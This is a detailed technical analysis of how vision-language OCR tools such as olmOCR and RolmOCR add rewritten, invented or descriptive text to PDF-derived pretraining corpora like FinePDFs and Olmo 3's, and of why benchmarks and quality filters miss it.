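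Retries are more likely to escape a loop at a higher temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature T, the model picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it assigned to that token. If "Mae" and "Mac" are single tokens and the model assigns "Mae" three times the probability of "Mac", it writes "Mac" about one time in five at a temperature of 0.8, but only about one time in 59,000 at 0.1.

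Version 1 had a default temperature of 0.8, which made loops rarer but added random errors. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo explain in *olmOCR 2* (2025) that version 2 starts each page at 0.1 and raises the temperature by 0.1 after each failure, to a maximum of 0.8. They attribute a gain of 4.6 points on the benchmark to this change. The 2026 overview by Poznanski and colleagues reports a gain of only about 0.3 points over a fixed temperature, perhaps because it uses a different baseline.

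A low temperature doesn't weaken the language prior. If the model assigns a higher probability to "Mac" than to the printed "Mae", it will write "Mac" almost every time. The pages that reach the highest temperature are those on which the model has already failed several times, and a retry that ends properly may still contain wrong words.

### Version 2: rebuilt pages and pass/fail tests

Ai2 released version 2 in October 2025. It is a newer Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1 transcripts of 267,962 pages, including 9,828 from national archives. Ai2 removed transcripts whose formulas or tables failed to display, but this filter doesn't check the wording. The transcripts also deliberately include short descriptions of images, which the team had tried to stop GPT-4o from writing for version 1. Version 2's output can therefore contain description alongside transcription.

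The benchmark score was about the same after training on the new labels (78.3) as after training on the old ones (78.5). Reinforcement learning helped more. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Scoring a transcript automatically requires a page whose exact contents are already known. To get such pages, Ai2 had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rebuild 2,186 real PDF pages as web pages. Claude analyzed each page's layout, wrote HTML to reproduce it, then compared an image of the result with the original and revised the HTML. This cost about 12 cents a page.

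Claude's reading errors don't matter because the rebuilt page replaces the original. If Claude reads 580 as 530, the new page shows 530, and 530 is the correct answer for the model in training. Software generated 30,381 pass/fail tests from the HTML. A test might check that one number is to the right of another in a table, or that a footer is missing from the transcript.

The model transcribed each rebuilt page 28 times, and each attempt was scored by the fraction of tests it passed, so passing 4 out of 6 scored 0.67. Training favored the attempts that did better than the others on the same page, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ai2 repeated this with six random seeds and averaged the resulting models' weights. The benchmark score rose from 78.5 to 82.4 overall and from 72.9 to 84.9 on tables, but reached only 47.7 on old scans.

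Ai2 could use the same method to train a model not to rewrite, by planting typos in the HTML, as in FaithC4, and rewarding exact copies. Its tests mostly check structure instead. Claude may also have corrected typos while rebuilding the pages, in which case the model rarely trained on pages where copying and correcting would produce different text.

### What olmOCR-Bench can detect

olmOCR-Bench consists of 1,402 PDFs and 7,010 pass/fail tests, about five per document. Many OCR benchmarks use edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a transcript into a reference text. Ai2 avoided it because it penalizes harmless differences, such as a caption placed after a paragraph instead of before it. It can also rank a formula with a wrong symbol above a correct formula written in different code. A pass/fail test checks one specific thing, for example that the cell above "4.5%" contains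 "2.4%".

These tests are better suited to checking structure than wording. Of them, 3,385 check formulas, 1,020 check tables, and 1,061 check the order of passages. Only 721 check that a passage of text is present, all of them on old scans or dense small print.

Several kinds of rewriting would pass the tests. The passage tests typically cover one to three sentences, so a changed name outside those sentences doesn't affect the score. They can also allow approximate matches, so "them" in place of "theme" may count as correct. The software converts quotation marks and hyphens to a standard form before comparing texts, so it would ignore altered quotation marks like those in the DAISY test.

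Invented text is even harder to catch, because the person who writes a test has to know what to look for. The 823 tests for unwanted text mostly target headers, footers and page numbers that appear on the page. A default test run on every document catches long repetitions and stray Chinese, Japanese or emoji characters, but not a fluent English paragraph that the model made up.

A bug in version 1 is direct evidence of this gap. Ai2's code for loading the training data skipped every blank page, so the model never learned to leave them blank and invented text instead. Ai2 fixed the code and retrained the model, but Poznanski and colleagues report a benchmark score of 78.5 both before and after. The score did not reflect a difference that would matter to users who process large numbers of documents.

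### Olmo's scores after training on the text

Ai2 also measured how the transcripts affect a language model. Its baseline was peS2o, a set of academic papers whose text was extracted with Grobid, an older tool for parsing scientific papers, and then cleaned using rules. Ai2 ran the PDFs of the same papers through olmOCR. It then took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, once with each version of the papers. This is a form of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that developers often use to compare data sources with little compute.

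| Benchmark | Task | Grobid text | olmOCR text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 61.1 | 61.1 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 75.0 | 76.4 | +1.4 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 42.3 | 43.7 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | 57.4 | 62.6 | +5.2 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from Google searches | 29.4 | 29.1 | −0.3 |
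| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun or blank refers to | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | | 53.9 | 55.2 | +1.3 |

Poznanski and colleagues discuss only the average gain of 1.3 points, 70 percent of which comes from HellaSwag. Without HellaSwag, the average gain is 0.4 points. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a gain that small may be due to chance.

HellaSwag's passages describe everyday activities, which academic papers hardly cover, so the gain probably comes from better-formed prose, with sentences in the right order and less stray page text, rather than from more knowledge. Part of it could also come from rewriting, if olmOCR's English is smoother than the original. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two versions differ in both the extraction tool and the cleaning.

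It also can't rule out damage to facts. The score on Natural Questions, which depends most directly on factual recall, hardly changed. But people typed those questions into Google, and few would depend on a surname or measurement that appears in a single paper. The result supports using olmOCR instead of Grobid for academic PDFs, at least for a model like this one, but doesn't show how much of the text olmOCR changed.

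### The Olmo 3 corpus

For Olmo 3, Ai2 collected PDFs with its own web crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crawl found 238 million different PDFs. After Ai2 removed spam and most non-English documents and transcribed the rest, 160 million remained. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million. Ai2 then used Google's Gemma 3 models to classify documents and filter out those with private information, which left 148 million. Further filters removed documents with too many tables or numbers, among others.

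The final pool contains 101 million documents and 972 billion tokens. PDF text made up 805 billion tokens, or 13.6 percent, of Ai2's mix for the main stage of pretraining. PDFs were also the basis of a later stage that taught the models to handle long inputs, since 22.3 million of the documents exceed 8,000 tokens.

Unlike Hugging Face, Ai2 sent all its PDFs through a VLM, and used pdftotext only for pages where olmOCR failed. It also excluded any document that needed this fallback for more than one page in 250. A single failed page therefore excluded any document of fewer than 250 pages, so the VLM wrote all the text in the remaining documents of that length.

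The transcripts come from olmOCR versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53. According to Ai2's release notes, the first public version was 0.1.58, in February 2025, so Olmo 3's PDF text was transcribed with pre-release versions. Those versions lacked the fix for invented text on blank pages, which came in August. They probably also lacked the lower starting temperature and the fix for a bug that put the image and the text in a different order than in training. The first public release scores 68.2 on the current benchmark, about the same as GPT-4o.

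In their 2026 overview, Poznanski and colleagues report that olmOCR version 2 leads GPT-4.1 by 11.3 points. That version did not exist when Ai2 made the PDF corpus for Olmo 3, but the overview gives the figure just after mentioning those PDFs, so readers could easily assume it applies to the version that transcribed them.

FaithC4 tested only olmOCR-2, so it doesn't show how often the older version changed words. The older version had embedded text to guide it, which should have helped with spelling, but it was a weaker model and probably ran at a higher temperature. As a rough estimate, if it changed one word in 10,000, as Marker did in the DAISY test, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, the 805 billion tokens would contain about 60 million changed words.

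Ai2 doesn't label any of this text synthetic. The Hugging Face dataset card for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* gives the source as "olmOCR Science PDFs" and the type as "Academic documents". A reader who knows what olmOCR is can work out that a VLM wrote the text. In the mid-training data, which includes some of the PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues mark 20 of the 24 sources "(synth)" but not the PDFs. The distinction is reasonable, because the marked sources are largely problems, answers and reasoning that models composed, whereas olmOCR is supposed to copy. But with only two categories, there is no way to mark a copy that contains some of the model's own words.

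Other developers can republish this text under a label that makes a stronger claim about its origin. Placeholder Labs has published a collection of academic text in which 418 billion of the 457 billion tokens come from Ai2's olmOCR transcripts. It names olmOCR in the description but calls the whole collection "organic". It chose the PDFs partly for "clean extraction", a criterion that a paragraph invented by olmOCR could easily meet.

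## FinePDFs: invented prose on blank and picture-only pages

RolmOCR, the vision-language model that transcribed part of FinePDFs, is closely related to olmOCR. On some pages with no text, it generated paragraphs of fluent English. Hugging Face estimated that this happened on about 0.1 percent of pages and removed the affected pages it could find.

The company released the dataset in September 2025 and described the invented pages in a later blog post. The post is dated January 6, 2025, but it reports tests from May 2025 and cites the Olmo 3 paper, which came out late that year. The PDF Association lists the post under January 6, 2026, so the printed year is a mistake.

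### Which files the VLM read

Hugging Face used a classifier to send scans to RolmOCR and other files to Docling. The classifier uses properties of the whole file and of eight random pages. The team trained it on PDFs they had labeled by hand.

On the files that needed OCR, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines recall, the share of scans the classifier finds, with precision, the share of flagged files that are scans. For example, a classifier that finds 80 percent of scans and is right about 64 percent of the files it flags would score 0.71. The detector in MinerU, another extraction tool, scored 0.67. The team tested on a fifth of its labeled files, which could have included only about 45 scans, so the gap may be due to chance.

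The team then set the classifier's threshold to catch as many scans as its GPU budget allowed, so it also sent RolmOCR many files that were not scans. By Hugging Face's count, about 238 million of the 1,156 million files that Common Crawl had stored whole, or 21 percent, went to RolmOCR. In the labeled sample, only 10 percent of files stored whole needed OCR, close to Doubrov's figure of 12 percent for scans on the web. RolmOCR also received all 131 million files that the team had downloaded again.

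If the labeled sample is representative, at least 200 million of the 369 million files sent to RolmOCR, more than half, had text that a parser could have read. This matters because reports and manuals made on a computer also have blank pages and full-page pictures. A parser returns nothing for these pages, but a VLM may invent text.

### A caption for a picture that isn't there

Hugging Face published one example in which the page was blank apart from some decorative handwriting. RolmOCR returned 156 words of invented text about a "network of connections in the image", in which the nodes stand for people and the lines for communication and influence. The text includes a reference to the network's "vibrant colors" and ends with a hope for more sustainable communities.

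The output reads like a caption, and RolmOCR's training data may explain why. According to *Introducing RolmOCR* (2025), Reducto made RolmOCR by training a newer Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the same pages that Ai2 had used for olmOCR. GPT-4o, which wrote the transcripts, tended to caption pictures, and Ai2's loading code skipped blank pages. If Reducto used that code, RolmOCR was never trained on a blank page paired with an empty answer.

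A model has to learn from examples that a blank page is overwhelming evidence for an empty transcript. Without them, the image does little to rule out any text, and the model's language prior determines what it writes. RolmOCR also receives no embedded text, which might have indicated that the page was empty. Its model card on Hugging Face gives a sample prompt for returning the document's plain text "as if you were reading it naturally", with no instruction for a page without text.

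Ai2 fixed the problem in olmOCR on August 13, 2025. Hugging Face had already picked its model using benchmark tests run in May, and it released the dataset less than four weeks after the fix. The team probably could not have detected the problem from benchmark scores, since Ai2's own score was the same before and after the fix.

### Searching for pages that begin with "The"

While reading samples of the output, the team noticed that the invented passages always began with the word "The". It had no time to train a classifier for blank pages, and running a large vision model over the whole corpus would have cost too much. So it ran a second VLM on only the pages whose transcript began with "The", to check whether each page was blank or purely graphic. If it was, the team dropped the page's text.

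The second step was needed because many real pages begin with "The", and deleting them all would have removed far more human writing than invented text. The second model looked at the page image, so it had evidence that no text-only check could have. Its task was also easier than transcription, because it only had to judge whether the page had anything to read.

The search is much less reliable for finding everything RolmOCR made up. An invented passage that began with "This" or "In" would never have reached the second model. The team found no such passages, but it found the pattern by reading samples, and an invented paragraph with an ordinary opening is hard to notice without opening the PDF.

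The search and the second model can also miss text invented on pages with a little real text. Suppose a page has a photograph and the caption "Figure 3. The old harbor", and RolmOCR copies the caption and then adds two paragraphs about maritime trade. The search skips the transcript because it begins with "Figure". Even if it began with "The", the second model could correctly answer that the page contains text, and the two paragraphs would stay. A name or table row invented in the middle of a normal page can remain for the same reasons.

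The second model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Reducto had fine-tuned to make RolmOCR. The two models could therefore make the same mistakes, such as treating faint decoration as writing. RolmOCR's further training and the different prompt may have made their mistakes differ, but Hugging Face gives no error rate for this step.

Readers of the dataset card alone would get a more reassuring picture. There Hugging Face writes that pages with little or no text "often produced hallucinated content" and that it used a VLM to find and discard them. The card doesn't mention that the VLM saw only pages beginning with "The". ("Often" is compatible with 0.1 percent, since most pages have plenty of text.)

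Part of the corpus could have been checked with less compute, and without a second VLM, by comparing each transcript with the PDF's embedded text. In a PDF made on a computer, a fluent transcript of a page with no embedded text is suspicious. Hugging Face doesn't describe trying this comparison. It wouldn't have helped with true scans, which lack embedded text.

### Other languages

Searching for "The" targets English text, but about 59 percent of the tokens in FinePDFs are in other languages. The search would have missed a Spanish paragraph if RolmOCR had invented one on a blank page of a Spanish report. It could catch an invented English paragraph there, and the page might also stand out in the dataset's page-by-page language labels.

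RolmOCR was an odd choice for this part of the corpus because its training pages came from English documents. Reducto presents support for non-English input as an advantage of its commercial systems over RolmOCR. Hugging Face warns that invented text, misspellings and missing content are worse in languages where the model had little training data.

Developers working in those languages also have the fewest alternatives. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovenian model with one training corpus that was 40 percent FinePDFs text in Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using the Italian part of FinePDFs and describes RolmOCR's share as "image-only pages", which omits the readable files that RolmOCR also processed.

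The text is still useful for training. In Hugging Face's tests, small models trained on FinePDFs did better than models trained on the company's web dataset in French, Chinese and Arabic, though not in Russian. But the tests used text from both Docling and RolmOCR, so we can't tell from them what either tool contributed.

### How many pages 0.1 percent is

RolmOCR failed on 14 percent of the files it received (51 million of 369 million), compared with 1 percent for Docling, and transcribed the other 318 million. Hugging Face doesn't give the number of pages, so an estimate needs a figure for pages per file.

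Three samples of PDFs provide one. The smallest is a set of 250 documents that Hugging Face used to time its parsers. The second is CCpdf, an earlier corpus taken from a single Common Crawl snapshot. The third, from *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026), is a collection of mostly Russian PDFs from Common Crawl.

| Sample | Pages per file | Pages transcribed by RolmOCR | Invented pages at 0.1 percent |
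|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's timing test (1,519 pages, 250 files) | 6.1 | 1.9 billion | 1.9 million |
| CCpdf (14.5 million pages, 1.1 million files) | 13.2 | 4.2 billion | 4.2 million |
| Mostly Russian PDFs (5 million pages, 300,000 files) | 16.7 | 5.3 billion | 5.3 million |

The middle row is probably the best guess, because CCpdf is the largest sample and covers many kinds of documents. The estimate assumes that the 0.1 percent refers to pages RolmOCR transcribed, which is the natural reading but not the only one. It also assumes that RolmOCR's files are of typical length. About a third of them were too large for Common Crawl to store whole, so the true figure could be higher. The 0.1 percent is also rounded, and it comes from a team that knew of only one pattern.

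If all 4.2 million pages were as long as the published example, they would contain about 650 million invented words. On the same assumptions, an average page in FinePDFs has about 350 words, so one invented page in 1,000 is about one invented word in 2,200. Marker changed one word in 10,000 in the DAISY test. So before the cleanup, blank pages may well have added more false words to the corpus than the rewriting of legible text did.

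Nobody has measured how many invented pages survived. If one in ten began with a word other than "The", the search would have missed about 470,000. Checking every page would have been expensive, though. At the team's best speed of 5.17 pages per second, transcribing 4.2 billion pages takes about 225,000 hours on an H100, and checking them with a second model of the same size would have taken a similar amount of time unless its answers were much shorter.

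Later steps removed many more documents, mostly duplicates. In *A Few Questions About the Implementation Details of the finepdfs Project*, a user named yoliax estimated how many files from each tool remained. Hugging Face had swapped the labels by mistake. With the labels corrected, the estimates are about 324 million documents from Docling and 150 million from RolmOCR, which a member of the team accepted. The larger figure can't be RolmOCR's, because RolmOCR had produced only 318 million files before these removals. So a VLM produced the text of nearly a third of the documents in the released corpus.

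### Why a quality score misses invented text

Hugging Face's 0-to-3 grade for extraction quality is very poorly suited to this problem. The prompt assigns a 0 for any garbage characters, a 1 for broken formulas or badly formed tables, and a 2 for stray spaces inside words.

The invented passage about the network of connections has none of these faults and would score 3. A genuine court ruling with one corrupted line scores 0. A filter that keeps only high-scoring documents would therefore keep the invented passage and remove the ruling.

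The team trained a small classifier to imitate the grades of Qwen3-235B, a large language model, because running the larger model on hundreds of millions of documents was impractical. The figures in Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-OCR-Quality classifier (English)* imply that the two agreed on about 60 percent of test samples. The classifier also scores only the start of a document and, if the document is long, the end. The higher score counts, and an invented page in the middle of a long report would be missed.

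Keeping only documents graded at least 2.5 removed 64 percent of the data without improving benchmark scores. The team tested this filter on small models, each with 1.67 billion parameters and trained on 36 billion tokens. Hugging Face now recommends against using any threshold.

The filter wasn't removing invented text, so this doesn't show that such text is harmless. If every document with an invented page passed the filter, the share of such documents in the corpus would have risen to about 2.8 times its original level. Hugging Face reports no comparison of models trained with and without the invented pages.

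The filter the team did apply to English documents, which targets spam and fake book downloads, has the same weakness. It removes documents that score below 1 on a different scale, where cohesive text with no educational value gets a 2.

### Tables and chart labels

The Docling side of the corpus had more visible problems, and the team could test fixes directly. To save computing time, the team had extracted tables with simple rules instead of a model, and many came out with misaligned columns or missing headers. It trained models on four versions of the text: with the tables as extracted, with cleaned tables, without the problematic tables, and without any tables.

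Removing all tables scored best on the team's 13 benchmark tasks, but only two of those tasks required understanding tables, and the team suspected that the choice of tasks had biased the comparison. It therefore used the second-best option, which was to clean the tables, for instance by dropping empty rows and columns.

That was a sensible decision, and it suggests limits to how far such tests can be trusted. A table of rainfall or election results may be the most informative part of a PDF, but a benchmark with few questions about tables barely measures what a model learned from it. Hugging Face also ranks the versions against one another before averaging, which hides the size of the winner's lead.

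For chart labels and other text inside pictures, the team tested three cutoffs for the share of characters that had to be letters, and also tried deleting all picture text. They adopted the strictest cutoff, 80 percent, because it did best, though all the results were close. A chart whose labels fall below the cutoff disappears from the training text unless a developer has a model describe it in words.

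## Figures and charts turned into sentences

A reader can check a transcript of a paragraph against the words on the page. A bar chart has a title, labels and bars, but no sentence about what the bars show. A model that writes "late sailings peaked in June" may be right, but it composed that sentence rather than copying it from the page.

A description of a chart is also harder to check than transcribed text. Word error rate requires a single correct text, but a chart can be described correctly in many ways. Someone therefore has to compare each claim with the picture, or with the data behind it, which a PDF rarely includes.

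### Labels, tables and descriptions

The most literal way to get text out of a figure is to transcribe the words printed in and around it, such as the axis labels and the author's caption. A developer can also have a model turn the chart into a data table. The table's headings come from the page, but if the chart has no printed values, the model estimates each number from the position of a bar or line. The remaining option is to describe the figure in sentences.

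*Retrieval or Representation?* (2026), a study of document search, includes the output of several tools for a page from a scaffolding company that contains a pie chart of the firm's products. Adobe's extractor returned only a link to an image file. EasyOCR, an open-source OCR program, returned the labels and percentages under the heading "Main Produds". A third output has a sentence explaining what the chart shows, a list of the shares, and an image link to example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The model that produced this output presumably made up the link. This was an easy chart to convert because the shares were printed on it.

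The paper presents these outputs as steps up in OCR quality. That makes sense for search, because a description adds words that a query might match. But in a corpus of human writing, each step replaces more of the author's words with a model's.

Descriptions also vary in how far they go beyond the picture. Nylund, Mankoff and Potluri (2025) use a four-level scale from earlier accessibility research in *MatplotAlt*. The first level covers the chart's type and axes, the second statistics such as the maximum, the third trends, and the fourth outside context. For the fourth level, they prompt the model to explain the data using current events and social and political background. The model has to supply this context from its training because it can't come from the image.

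### What current tools do with a picture

The defaults differ widely. The table below draws on documentation from Docling, Nanonets, Mistral AI and LandingAI, a prompt printed in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), and olmOCR 2's default prompt, as reprinted in *olmOCR 2 7B 1025*, a page by the hosting company Doubleword.

| Tool | What a picture becomes by default | How the text marks a model's description |
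|---|---|---|
| Docling | A placeholder; descriptions are optional | No mark unless the developer turns it on |
| olmOCR 2 | A description | As alternative text in a Markdown image link |
| Nanonets-OCR2 | The printed caption, or a description if there is none | The same image tag for both |
| Mistral OCR | An image link; descriptions on request | In fields that the user defines |
| LandingAI's parser | A description | As a "caption" in a block labeled as a figure |
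| OvisOCR3 | An image tag with coordinates | No description to mark |

When a developer turns on Docling's image descriptions, the default model is SmolVLM-256M, which has about 1/27 as many parameters as olmOCR. According to Docling's *Pipeline options*, the default prompt asks for a few sentences about the image, with a limit of 200 tokens, and doesn't mention charts. A newer example, Docling's *Picture description inline*, still uses SmolVLM by default but shows how to choose another model or write a prompt for technical figures. The default settings also turn off random sampling, so the model should write the same description of an image every time, and comparing two runs wouldn't expose a mistake.

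Docling's internal record of a document has optional fields for the name of the model that wrote a description and the model's confidence in it. Most of this information can be lost when Docling exports the document as Markdown. By default, the export includes the descriptions without marking them, but developers can turn on marking or leave the descriptions out.

Docling's *Advanced chunking & serialization*, a guide to splitting documents for search, includes an example of an unlabeled picture description. The sample output begins with the title of Docling's own technical report, followed by an image placeholder, a sentence about "a cartoon image of a duck holding a paper", the version number, and the authors' names. The guide then shows how to add the label "Picture description:", but the printed result still contains the unlabeled sentence just below the labeled one.

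olmOCR 2 handles this differently. Its default prompt asks the model to put each figure in a Markdown image link, with a description in brackets and the figure's coordinates in the file name. This matches the training data for version 2, in which Poznanski and colleagues deliberately included image descriptions. Ai2's README lists equations, tables and handwriting among the tool's features, but not descriptions.

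A short program could find and delete most of these image links, so they are easier to remove than unmarked sentences. But the links don't show whether a person or a model wrote the text, because people use the same syntax when they write alternative text for their own pictures. Nanonets' tag is also ambiguous, because the prompt tells the model to put the printed caption in it if there is one and to write a description otherwise. Nanonets kept that instruction in its second version. LandingAI calls its model-written descriptions "captions", the usual word for text that the author put under a figure.

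The standard benchmarks, OmniDocBench and olmOCR-Bench, give developers little help in choosing among these tools, because a tool could score well on both and still get the trend wrong in every chart. The usual OmniDocBench prompt for general-purpose models, reprinted in *WildHandBench* (2026), tells them to ignore the contents of figures. None of the six kinds of test in olmOCR-Bench checks whether a description is true.

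### How often the descriptions are wrong

The most detailed error counts come from Nylund and colleagues, who built a tool that adds descriptions to charts made with Matplotlib, a Python library. Using Matplotlib, they redrew the charts from VisText, a collection of simple bar, line and area charts with data tables and human-written descriptions. They then had GPT-4 Turbo describe the charts, and they labeled the errors in 100 of the descriptions by hand.

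They did the same for 100 figures from Matplotlib's own gallery, which are more varied and often more complex. In another test on the simple charts, they also gave the model each chart's data table and a description that ordinary software had generated from the chart's code. The table shows how many descriptions out of 100 had each kind of error.

| Error | Simple charts, image only | Gallery figures, image only | Simple charts, with data and software description |
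|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong position, such as the wrong year for a peak | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong trend | 22 | 3 | 11 |
| Wrong title, label or other printed text | 34 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong axis range or scale | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Other false claim that fits the description | 22 | 31 | 5 |
| Any factual error | 81 | 54 | 43 |
| No error of any kind | 10 | 33 | 50 |

A description could have more than one error, but if it gave a wrong value while describing a trend, the researchers counted only the wrong value. The number in the trend row is therefore probably a little low.

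The "other false claim" row is the most worrying for training data, because nobody could notice these errors without seeing the picture. In one gallery figure, two plots of the same signal both had a clear spike near a frequency of 100, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the first had no single prominent peak and the second had a distinct one. Someone reading only the text would conclude that the second method revealed a peak that the first missed.

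Supplying the data helped a lot, but it also introduced errors. The software behind the added descriptions did not recognize area charts, and the model usually repeated this mistake even when it could have corrected it from the image or the data table. Without those errors, 65 of the 100 descriptions would have been fully correct instead of 50. olmOCR's document anchoring carries a similar risk, since a model that relies on extra text may copy errors in that text. Developers also wouldn't have the chart data to supply for most PDFs.

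GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to today's best models. A newer study, *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), had models turn charts into data tables and found better results for labels but still many wrong numbers. The researchers divided each result so that the correct share and four kinds of error add up to 100 percent. Label errors made up at most 1.4 percent, while wrong values made up 19 to 40 percent and missing data points 22 to 42 percent, depending on the model.

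Even for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, wrong values accounted for 22.8 percent and data points that weren't in the chart for another 10.1 percent. The scoring depends on how far off each number is, so 22.8 percent doesn't mean that share of the numbers was wrong. Line and area charts were the hardest, because the model has to read values off a curve. Combining several answers from the same model raised the correct share by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points. This wouldn't help with Docling's default settings, because the model should give the same answer each time.

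The third set of counts is from *ChartCap* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training models to describe charts. The researchers examined 100 captions from existing models and found a wrong maximum or minimum in 20, an invented axis in 13 and a missing data series in 7. The first two counts are close to GPT-4 Turbo's 20 wrong values and 10 axis errors per 100 simple charts, although the studies used different charts and defined the errors differently.

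Automatic scores catch these errors poorly. When the ChartCap team corrected the most common error, wrong maxima and minima, by hand, its own caption score rose by only 1.3 percent, the smallest gain for any error type. Correcting the invented axes raised it by 6.1 percent. Nylund and colleagues also tried BLIP, a model that estimates the probability that a caption matches an image. On the simple charts, its average estimate was above 0.9975 for every method they tested, including the one with factual errors in 81 of 100 descriptions.

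A developer could reduce errors by asking for vaguer descriptions. When VL-T5, a small model trained on VisText, also received each chart's data as a table, 59 of its 100 descriptions had no factual errors, though under the study's rules even a blank description would count as error-free. Of the 100 descriptions, 95 lacked information needed to understand the chart, usually because they gave only the general trend.

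### One false trend in a ferry report

Suppose the ferry company from the earlier example publishes a report with a line chart of late sailings on its two routes. The chart plots these numbers, which are invented for this example:

| Route | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 34 | 29 | 25 |
| South | 22 | 25 | 27 | 31 |

Late sailings fell on the North route and rose on the South route. A model describes the chart, and the developer exports the page without marking the description. A language model trained on the page would then see this text:

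> In 2022 we added two daily crossings to the South route.
>
> The line chart shows late sailings on two routes from 2021 to 2024. Late sailings on the North route fell from 40 to 25. The South route shows a similar decline, ending at 31.
>
> Figure 4. Late sailings by route.

The company wrote the first and last lines, and the model wrote the rest. Every number is correct, and the only false part is "a similar decline". The text omits the South route's starting value of 22, so no one could find the mistake without the chart. The mistake also changes what the page implies about the company's decision to add crossings, because the text says delays decreased afterward when the data show an increase.

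In pretraining, the language model learns to predict "decline" after "similar" the same way it learns to predict the company's own words. Hugging Face's extraction grade would not flag the passage.

A data table would have been safer here. If the model had misread the South route's 27 as 24, the table would still show late sailings rising from 22 to 31. A table with missing or invented points can also mislead, but a reader can still work out the trend from the numbers it contains.

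### How much of this reaches training data

Descriptions, even accurate ones, can add far more model-written text to a document than transcription errors do. If a ten-page report has 10,000 tokens and five figures, and the model uses Docling's full 200 tokens to describe each figure, about one token in 11 of the final text comes from descriptions. By comparison, Marker changed one word in 10,000 in the DAISY test.

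In FinePDFs, Hugging Face kept text that Docling copied from pictures. The closest thing to picture descriptions in the corpus is caption-like text that RolmOCR invented for some pages, which Hugging Face tried to remove.

Olmo 3's PDF text may contain some descriptions of figures, because Ai2 may not have kept every GPT-4o caption out of the transcripts that trained version 1 of olmOCR. Ai2 deliberately included descriptions in version 2's training pages, but those pages trained an OCR model, not a general language model. Anyone who builds a pretraining corpus with version 2's default prompt will get descriptions in the text unless they remove them.

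Recaptioned image datasets also contain model-written descriptions, but label them openly. A model writes new captions for existing pictures, and developers use the pairs to train models that work with images. *OmniCaptioner* (2025) describes a captioning system that prompts a model to give a chart's printed text, a Markdown version and the main trends in one answer. The result mixes copied words with the model's own, as the ferry page does. But a caption that stays paired with its picture is easier to check, and a developer who knows that a model wrote it can replace it when a better model is available.

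Labeled captions also let developers compare sources. ChartCap trained the same small model on two caption datasets and tested it on VisText. Training on ChartCap's captions improved the model, while training on ChartSumm's made it worse than before. Developers can't easily run such a test on descriptions scattered unmarked through millions of PDFs.

### What is lost without descriptions

Without a description, a text-only model may learn nothing from a figure. Many scientific papers present their main measurements in charts, and the text often discusses only the most striking measurements. Labels copied from a chart, such as "0 5 10 May June July", reveal the topic but not the result. OvisOCR3's image tag records the figure's coordinates, so someone could return to it later, but a language model can't learn the figure's contents from them.

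Authors rarely write alternative text, the short description of an image that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. Nylund and colleagues cite an analysis of 100,000 computational notebooks, documents that combine code, text and charts. In those notebooks, 99.81 percent of the images produced by code had no alternative text. Nearly all of those images would have no description unless a machine wrote one.

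A description with one wrong number may still be more useful than no description, especially if it correctly explains what the chart compares. An error is riskiest when the figure is the only source for a fact, because no other document would contain the correct information. A model can copy the numbers from a pie chart with printed percentages, but it has to estimate them from an unlabeled curve. A developer could reasonably have the model describe charts with printed values in full, and give only the subject and axes of unlabeled curves.

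## Qwen3 and Nemotron-CC-Math: language models that clean extracted text

Some developers add a second model to edit the extracted text. Unlike a vision-language model, which receives the page itself, this second model receives only the text and cannot check its edits against the page. Alibaba did this with PDFs for Qwen3, a family of open language models it released in 2025, but disclosed very little about how. NVIDIA did it with mathematical web pages and published the prompt.

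### Qwen3's two steps

The Qwen3 technical report describes the process in three sentences, which Stanford CRFM reproduces in its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a review of the company's disclosures. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that Alibaba had fine-tuned for the job, first read "a large volume of PDF-like documents". Qwen2.5, a language model, then refined the recognized text, which, according to the Qwen3 report, "helps improve its quality". The two steps produced trillions of tokens. Qwen3's full training set has 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages.

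"Trillions" must mean at least two trillion. If Alibaba trained on all of that text, at least one in 18 of its training tokens went through both models, and its PDF text is at least two and a half times as large as Olmo 3's.

The three sentences omit the prompt for the second step, the size of the Qwen2.5 model, an error rate for either model, and the share of words that the second model changed. Qwen2.5 may have only deleted page numbers and rejoined broken lines, or it may have rewritten whole paragraphs. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba zero on all three of its measures of how well developers explain their data processing. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a newer Alibaba VLM on OmniDocBench and other OCR tests, but those scores cover only the first step, before a text-only model processes the transcript.

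### Editing without the page

The formula from the FaithC4 section also describes the second step, with the transcript in place of the image:

P(text | transcript) ∝ P(transcript | text) × P(text)

The refining model has only the transcript and what it learned about language in training. It doesn't receive the original page, so it can't check the page for anything the transcript lost.

A language model can still correct some errors in extracted text without seeing the original page. It can change "rnet" to "met" or delete a repeated line. If it receives enough of the document at once, it can also detect that a surname is spelled one way on page 3 and another on page 40. Kolak and colleagues cut the error rate of an old OCR program by about two thirds without going back to the page.

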